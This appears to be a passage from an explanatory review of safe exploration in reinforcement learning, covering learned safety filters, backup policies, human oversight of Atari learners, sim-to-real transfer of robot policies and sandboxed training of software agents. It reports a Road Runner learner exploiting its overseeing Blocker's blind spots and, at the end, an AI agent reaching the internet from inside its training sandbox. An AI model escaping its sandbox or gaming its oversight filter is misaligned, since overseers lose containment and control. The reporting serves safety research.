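$$\min_{Q}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The last part fits the estimates to their usual targets $y$. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ raises the estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ favours and lowers them for actions that are common in the data. If the critic can set each estimate separately, the minimum lies at

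$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the recorded actions in state $s$ that were $a$. Suppose an action makes up 20 per cent of the records but the new policy would choose it 60 per cent of the time. With $\alpha=0.05$, its estimated danger rises by 0.10. For the only other action, with shares of 80 and 40 per cent, the estimate falls by 0.025. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimates rise by 0.05. This average is never too low as long as the targets are right, but the estimate for a single action can be.

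Before each step, the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the least dangerous one, because it has no backup policy to use instead.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure per episode is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+K-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

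Here $\chi$ is the chosen limit, $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes, $K$ is the same allowance for the policy change as in Constrained Policy Optimization, and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate of danger, which is meant to cancel $K$. In the proof's worst case, with a limit of $\delta=0.01$ on the policy change and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28 to bring the bound down to $\chi$. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so a useful guarantee requires much smaller policy updates or a shorter horizon.

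Even when the bound is useful, it limits the probability of failure under each policy, not the number of failures in training. In the main experiments, the limit $\chi$ was 0.03, so a learner that met it exactly for 1,000 episodes would fail about 30 times. The researchers consider zero failures impossible in their setting because the learner's only information about danger is a signal that a failure has occurred.

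They tested the method on five simulated tasks, which included steering round traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, and walking on four legs. It reduced failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures still occurred when they set $\chi$ to zero, mainly because the critic's early estimates were inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. This is an improvement for a robot that can survive a fall, but even half as many crashes would be too many for a machine that a single crash would destroy.

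Bharadhwaj and colleagues also list the safety layer among methods that become safe only after training, but Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training. Both can be right only if the random pre-training episodes count as part of training.

### Handing control to a backup policy

Some systems fail if they do nothing. A drone with its rotors off falls, and a pole on a stationary cart tips over. Changing one action may not prevent the failure, so the filter needs a policy that can return the system to a safe state over many steps.

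*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) trains this backup policy first. The paper compares it to a hiker's skill at keeping their balance, which works the same way everywhere and so lets them cross unfamiliar ground safely. The backup policy practises in a simulator, where it can start from any state and fail without doing damage. A second policy then learns to reach target positions, with the backup ready to take over.

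The program decides when to switch by estimating how long the backup policy would need to return the system to a safe set of states, such as those where the pole is almost upright and still. The backup earns a reward of 1 for every step inside this set. If it arrives after $n$ steps and stays there, its total discounted reward is $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, so the program can calculate $n$ from the critic's estimate of that total. The critic estimates a range of possible totals, and the program uses the average of the worst 10 per cent.

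For the cart and pole, the backup takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to recover. It keeps control until the exploring policy proposes an action from which the backup could recover in 30 steps or fewer. The backup also takes over if a second critic predicts that the system will come too close to its limits.

The cart learned for 500,000 steps in each of 12 runs, and a simulated drone learned for a million steps in each of nine. The worst cart run had 27 failures and the worst drone run had 7, while some runs had none. With the filter, the cart reached about 70 per cent of its targets, compared with 98 per cent without it. Some targets lay close to the end of the track, where the backup kept intervening. The drone reached almost as many targets with the filter as without it.

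When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both switching thresholds for the cart to 30 steps, no run had a failure, but the cart reached few targets. With both at 70, it failed far more often. For the drone, equal thresholds were safer than unequal ones. A designer would therefore have to tune these settings for each machine, and a poor choice would cause failures.

Every time the cart failed, the backup policy was already in control. The filter had detected the danger too late for the backup to recover. In a typical case, the critics disagreed sharply just before the failure, which suggests that the backup had practised little in such states. The four backup policies for the cart came from the same training procedure with different random seeds. One had no failures in its three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. Because the training procedure does not guarantee a reliable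 backup policy, a designer has to test each one.

### Dyna-SAuR: avoiding the unknown as well

A learned filter can be wrong in states that were missing from its training data. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train their filter to avoid unfamiliar states as well as failures. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

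1. Seven neural networks learn the dynamics from the data collected so far. Where their predictions disagree, the model counts as uncertain.
2. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and a large penalty ends the trial when it leaves that region. A small extra charge discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.
3. A control policy trains behind the filter, partly in the model and partly on the real system.
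4. The new data make the model certain about more states, so the next filter can permit more.

Like the safety layer, the filter draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions and moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. But the filter learns where to put the boundary from long simulated sequences, so it can account for later consequences. For a cart whose motor force ranges from −1 to 1, it might permit any force above −0.5 when the pole leans slightly, but only forces above 0.8 when the pole leans far over.

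Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart that had to carry its pole almost to the end of the track, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state values and six motors. The walker had to keep its body between a minimum and a maximum height. This requires planning ahead, because once the walker has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep its body within those limits.

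Across ten runs of each task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods: a Lagrangian version of PPO, an earlier learned filter, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. For the walker, the paper shows the number of failures only in a plot with a logarithmic scale. Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the other two safe methods on the cart and about as much as the Lagrangian method on the walker. The learner with no safety mechanism earned the most on both tasks.

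These counts also leave out any failures during initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR needs data for its first model, and Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker without any safety limits. They used controllers that could balance the systems, but added noise to the actions and replaced every second action with a random one. Methods that could not use this data practiced for the same number of steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair.

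The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. The four-legged A1 robot takes 20 actions per second. At that rate, the walker's 4 million steps would take about 56 hours, whereas the A1 learned to walk in 20 minutes. The walker needs so much data because the filter has to predict the effects of many combinations of commands to its six motors. Old logs could replace the initial data, but logs from careful operators would rarely include these combinations.

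Dyna-SAuR's filter has not been proven to keep the real system safe. Its safety depends on the model being accurate wherever the networks agree. For the cart, the researchers checked this accuracy on two slices of the state space and found only small one-step errors in the region the model classified as certain. For the walker, they list the slow expansion of that region as a limitation.

### A person as the filter

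A person who understands the task can block dangerous actions before the learner has failed even once. *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, tested this on three Atari games. A person watched the game in slow motion and, whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, replaced it with a safe one and penalized the learner. After about four hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate these decisions, took over, and the game returned to full speed.

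Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers declared certain events catastrophic. In *Pong*, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In *Road Runner*, the player must not lose a life on the first level. The researchers chose events that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person did not have to plan far ahead.

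With its dangerous actions blocked, the learner caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. A comparison learner that was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this was mainly because it forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent as training continued. The Blocker for *Pong* also prevented every catastrophe when used with other learners, including one previously rewarded for causing them.

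*Road Runner* was harder because the learner could score more points by losing a life at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The first Blocker prevented most deaths early in training, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to run along the top edge of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect this danger because the position looked unlike its training examples.

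Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 for a learner with no oversight, but still about 100 deaths in a million frames. A learner that gains from getting past its filter will in effect search for the filter's errors, so a low error rate on earlier data may not last.

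They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

$$\text{time}=t\times\rho\times N ,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In *Pong*, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But the learner was attempting catastrophes often at that stage. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and at that ratio collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. The more careful the learner is, the longer a person has to wait for examples of danger.

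For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe, they estimated that a person would have to oversee training for at least a year, because the learners of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments. One remedy they suggested is a learner that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early on, which would give the Blocker its examples sooner but is safe only if the person catches every attempt.

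### Where a filter's knowledge of danger comes from

A filter can protect a learner from the first step onward only if the knowledge it relies on exists before learning begins. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge this, calling safety without any prior knowledge an ill-defined problem. When a paper reports few or no failures, readers therefore need to know when the count began and what happened before then.

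Whether a filter has to learn from failures depends on what it can measure. A safety layer could in principle collect all its data well below the limit, like the learner that read the pump's pressure gauge, if the signal responds similarly nearer the limit. A critic that receives only a failure signal can't learn from safe trials how close they came to failure, so it needs examples of failure, from its own trials or someone else's.

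A cautious controller that takes over in time can also keep data collection safe, as Dalal and colleagues assume for industrial plants. But someone must already know how early it has to act, which depends on the same dynamics the filter is meant to learn. Human overseers rely on experience with similar situations, so they may miss a danger that is new to them too. The backup policy for the cart and the drone learned from failures in a simulator. Those failures did no damage, but the policy protects a real machine only if that machine behaves like the simulator.

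## Moving the dangerous trials into simulation

Many roboticists train the whole policy in a simulator, not just a backup policy. In their view, a robot should learn as the Atari learner did, in an emulator where it can fail any number of times, and should act in the real world only once it has finished learning. It would then not need safe exploration.

According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, most current work on two-legged robots trains them in simulation and then deploys on hardware, which remains the most practical and scalable approach even though the transfer takes considerable effort. Simulation is especially useful when the skill itself involves failing. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes how a G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree, learned to soften its falls and stand up again. In the simulator, 4,096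 copies of the robot practised at once, first on flat ground and then on uneven terrain, taking more falls than a real humanoid would probably survive. The finished policy then ran on a real G1 with no further training.

### Thousands of slightly different robots

The usual method has four steps:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, using measurements and the manufacturer's data.
2. A graphics processor runs thousands of these copies in parallel. Each copy gets its own randomly drawn values for properties that the engineers are unsure of, such as mass, friction and delay. This is *domain randomisation*.
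3. A single policy controls all the copies and learns from all of them. When a copy falls, the simulator resets it.
4. The engineers load the policy onto the real robot unchanged, which they call *zero-shot transfer*.

If $\xi$ is the list of varied properties and $p(\xi)$ the distribution from which the program draws them, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

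its average reward over all the simulated robots. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one more of these variations.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They varied the robots' mass, the friction, the joint-controller settings and the delay before an action took effect, and for the G1 also the centre of mass. The simulator pushed each robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version. Each attempt ended after 20 seconds, or sooner if any part of the body except the feet touched the ground. In a second experiment, with four graphics cards, policies learned to copy recorded human movements, and a real G1 then performed a dance lasting more than two minutes. The evidence from the real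 robots consists of demonstrations, as the learning curves measure performance in simulation.

The amount of practice explains the appeal. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained policies for the Go2, a four-legged Unitree robot, on 1.966 billion steps each. The policy chooses 50 actions a second, so one real robot would need

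$$\frac{1{,}966{,}000{,}000}{50\times 86{,}400}\approx 455 \text{ days}$$

of continuous walking to collect the same experience.

Randomisation also helps with differences between robots of the same design. Such differences lowered every score when the Atari policies moved to a second joystick robot. The American company Figure reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ten of its humanoids walked using the same neural network, with no individual adjustment. Figure is describing its own product, but it acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

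Even that is too optimistic, because the policy is trained to maximize average reward. Suppose the robot falls only when the floor is in the most slippery tenth of the range and the delay is in the longest tenth. If the two vary independently, this affects 1 per cent of the simulated robots, and their falls barely lower the average, but a real robot with a slow controller on a polished floor would fall every time.

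### What nobody thought to vary

The *simulation gap* is the difference between the simulator's dynamics and those of the real system. Engineers also have to deal with differences in what the robot observes and how it carries out commands. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that varying the look of a simulated scene does not address errors in the dynamics or the motors.

According to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the real robot should ideally fall within the range of simulated robots for randomisation to close the gap. Engineers can often arrange this for a property they know about. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured how quickly a real joint responded to a command, then varied the delay between 0 and 20 milliseconds in training. An automatic method can also start from measured values and widen each range as long as the policy still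 works at its edges. But *Physical AI* points out that such a method adjusts only the properties someone has selected.

Dao and Fern tested the effect of leaving an important property off the list. They had trained their Go2 policy with random variation in body mass, joint-controller settings and floor friction. In a simulated test, they added a spring with a stiffness of 75 newton-metres per radian to one rear-leg joint. When the joint is 0.1 radians from the spring's rest position, the spring applies a torque of 7.5 newton-metres, even if the joint isn't moving. Friction only resists movement, and extra inertia matters only when the joint speeds up or slows down, so no values of friction and inertia can imitate the spring.

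A search program fitted the simulated joint's friction and inertia to data from the robot with the spring. Policies retrained in the resulting simulator did far worse than the original policy. Calibrating the wrong parameters can thus make a simulator less useful. A more flexible correction worked much better, using a small neural network to add a torque based on the joint's recent positions and speeds. After retraining with it, the policy did about as well as one retrained with the true spring.

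According to Dao and Fern, varying every property of the simulation as widely as possible makes the task harder, lengthens training and can produce a policy that is too cautious to be useful. Engineers can instead push the simulated robot with random forces, which needs less tuning than a long list of properties and can transfer to the real robot about as well. But forces that change at random from moment to moment tend to cancel out, unlike the force of a spring, which keeps pulling in the same direction.

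### When the policy meets the machine

Dao and Fern also tested their policies on a real Go2, first with a spring tied to a rear leg and then walking on its hind legs without the spring. The hind-leg policy hardly drifted in simulation. On the real robot, they gave each command for four seconds and measured by hand where the robot ended up. They then recorded 64 four-second runs, just over four minutes of data, used them to correct the simulator, and retrained the policy there.

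| Real Go2, commanded motion | Largest position error before | After correcting the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Spring attached, forwards at 1 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.25 m |
| Spring attached, sideways at 1 m/s | Policy failed | 0.21 m |
| On hind legs, sideways at 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |

The correction took little effort to obtain. With the spring attached, the robot could not walk sideways quickly during data collection, but data from slower runs was enough for it to master higher speeds later.

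The same method failed on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Whenever Dao and Fern commanded the real robot to walk backwards, it became unstable and fell, so they had no recordings of it walking backwards and could not find a correction that reproduced the fall in simulation. The real robot fell in the same way under the retrained policies. Adding recordings of falls would not have solved this, because a robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and the search program can match such data by making the simulated robot fail for any reason.

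Digit's case brings back the problem that simulation was meant to avoid. To correct a simulator, engineers need data from the real machine in the situations where the simulator is wrong. If the machine fails in those situations, they have to either let it fail to collect the data or find a safe way to approach them, which is safe exploration.

Other groups found similar gaps while developing robots that later worked. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports behaviours that looked fine in simulation but often made the real robot stumble, because its ankles were too stiff to adjust when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The researchers added random roughness to the simulated ground only after seeing this. In *AGILE* (2026), all five tasks eventually transferred to real humanoids, but the main failures before that came from errors in simulating motors and contact, and from policies that commanded movements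 real motors could not follow. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a Booster T1 that was unsteady after simulated training and walked more smoothly and upright after 80 to 590 seconds of real data. This is weaker evidence against the usual method, because the researchers had removed most of the reward terms that normally discourage wasteful movement.

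Seo and colleagues regard such failures as part of a development cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find out what the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again until the policy is reliable. Each round takes only fifteen minutes of training, but it still includes a trial on the robot that may fail. Reducing many thousands of falls to a few is a large improvement for a humanoid that can stand up again, but a robot whose first failure is permanent may not get another trial.

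### The forecast of 2019

When Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in 2019, they acknowledged that most reinforcement learners trained mainly or entirely in simulation, where safety hardly mattered. They expected that some things, such as how people interact with AI systems, would be too hard to simulate, so researchers would start to train learners directly in the real world and would need safe exploration to do it.

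The forecast has not come true for walking so far. Simulators have become much faster, and Dao and Fern call training in simulation the dominant method for legged robots. Walking is well suited to simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's body and the ground under its feet.

Robots that handle objects have moved closer to what Ray and colleagues expected, though by a different method. Many now use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training data for these models has grown from tens of thousands of episodes in which a person steered the robot to tens of thousands of hours from many robots. Developers add videos of people, simulation and the robot's own attempts. Much of the experience is therefore real, but a person controlled the robot for a large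 part of it, so the robot did not have to explore.

Reinforcement learning on the real machine often comes afterwards. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a pretrained model that improves through its own attempts at a task, while people step in to correct it. It can fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four real tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. Simulation still contributes, as in a project cited in *Physical AI* that combined real demonstrations with simulated data and raised average success on six real tasks from 45 to 83 per cent.

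These robots can learn on the job partly because most of their failures are mild. A badly folded shirt takes someone a minute to fix. Failures are more serious for humanoids that have to balance, and *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) lists safety and the labour of resetting the robot among the main obstacles to training them in the real world. Researchers usually hang the humanoid from a fixed frame, which restricts the movements it can practise. In the paper, a second robot, an arm with force sensors, replaced the frame and trained a humanoid to walk at a precise speed and to swing itself up.

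Ray and colleagues were partly right about where learning would happen, but practice on real systems has mostly been a last stage of training for policies that already work fairly well. Supervision and tasks that tolerate mistakes have provided much of the safety that they expected from safe exploration algorithms.

### Filtering actions inside the simulator

A designer can combine simulation with the methods for safe exploration. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) put a safety filter inside the simulator, so that the policy learns to behave safely and can later run on the robot without the filter. They left it off the robot because a humanoid has little computing power to spare, and a filter that relies on noisy estimates of the robot's position can make the wrong correction.

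The filter uses a *control barrier function* $h(q)$, which is positive when the robot's position $q$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For an obstacle, $h$ can be the distance between the robot's edge and the obstacle's edge. The filter permits a velocity $v$ only if

$$\nabla h(q)\cdot v \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(q),$$

where $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest. The robot may approach the obstacle, but has to slow down as it gets closer. With $\alpha=2$ per second, it can approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away and at up to 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres. If the policy proposes more, the filter makes the smallest change that meets the condition, using a short formula like the one in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer.

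The policy also pays a penalty for needing the correction:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h\cdot v_{\text{policy}}+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{policy}}-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1 .$$

Suppose the robot is half a metre from an obstacle and the policy proposes driving straight at it at 1.5 m/s. The filter cuts this to 1 m/s. The first term is $-0.5$, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the rest is $e^{-1}-1\approx-0.63$, so the penalty is about $-1.13$ before weighting. The simulated robot doesn't collide, but the penalty still trains the policy to avoid such proposals.

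Yang, Werner and colleagues compared several versions on a simple simulated task, in which a disc had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | With the filter at deployment | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

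A policy trained with the filter but without the penalty did worse when run without the filter than one trained with no protection at all. The filter had corrected its mistakes during training, so it did not learn to avoid them. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in performance without a filter, and the gap between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent could be chance. The filter's contribution is clearer when training includes random disturbances to the disc's movements. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time without a filter, against 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the penalty alone.

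They then trained policies for the G1 in 4,096 parallel simulations and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered round obstacles its camera had located, even when the operator's command would have driven it into them. For stairs, $h$ was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, to teach the robot not to catch its toe. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge them from its joint movements. It climbed steps 14 and 15 centimetres high outdoors and 30 centimetres high indoors. On the indoor steps, it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the filter and penalty.

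These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over from simulation to a physical robot, but they don't measure how often it fails. In the simple task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1 to 7.3 per cent, even though the simulator was exact. The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified model with the filter switched on. A designer who cannot accept a collision would have good reason to keep a filter on the robot as well, if its sensors and computer can support one.

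### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the simulator for a more modest purpose. Their method, SOOPER, gets only its first policy there, or from recorded data, and continues to learn on the real machine. This *policy prior* can be slow and clumsy, but it has to be safe. If $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $u$ a bound on the simulation gap, the prior must meet the cost limit under all dynamics that satisfy

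$$\lvert f(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\rvert \le u(s,a).$$

On the real machine, a second policy explores, and the prior serves as its backup. Before each action $a_t$, the program checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this episode and $d$ the limit. $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the prior takes over after this action. It adds a surcharge wherever the learned model of the dynamics is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the program expects a further cost of 3 and the surcharge is 4, the total is 11, so the prior takes over. Once more data have reduced the surcharge to 1, the total for the same action is 8 and the learner may try it. (The example leaves out discounting.)

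The exploring policy trains in the learned model, where it can break the limits freely. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would have taken over, and the policy receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The policy therefore gains nothing by forcing a takeover, and does better only by finding a safe route that earns more than the prior's. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will reduce the surcharge.

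Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the average cost within the limit in every episode of training, and that the reward it loses while exploring grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They tested it on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained under. In all five, SOOPER met the limit throughout training and earned about as much reward as, or more than, any of three other methods that also met it. They also tested it on a real racing car, using a task much like Vignola and colleagues' and a prior from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward.

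The limit applies to average cost, so, as with any limit on an average, a robot can stay within it and still suffer a permanent failure. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems. The proof also requires known bounds on how abruptly the dynamics change, and a prior that is safe in practice. Digit's walking policy would not have qualified as a prior for walking backwards, although nothing in the simulator indicated that it was unsafe.

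If the simulator is wrong in an unexpected way, a robot running only a CBF-RL policy has nothing to catch the error. SOOPER can detect unfamiliar dynamics and fall back on the prior, but the prior may come from the same simulator. So both methods still need someone to establish how large the simulation gap can be, using evidence about the real machine.

### Sandboxes for software agents

AI agents that operate computers can train in a similar way. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where a program can run code and change files without affecting anything else. If an agent deletes every file in it, the trainer can restore a saved copy, just as an emulator restores a saved game. This works only while nothing the agent does has effects outside the sandbox. If the agent sends a message to an outside server, restoring the sandbox does not take the message back, and restarting *Pong* likewise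 does not repair a worn gear in the joystick robot.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had reached the internet from inside its sandbox during a training run (The Business Times, *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause*, 2026). The company has since introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) rejects relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

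Stricter isolation makes the training environment less like the world where the agent will work. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an offline collection of web material that OpenAI's agents now practise on. A stored page cannot respond in every way that a live site would, so the agent first encounters some consequences of its actions after training, as a walking robot does when it leaves the simulator.
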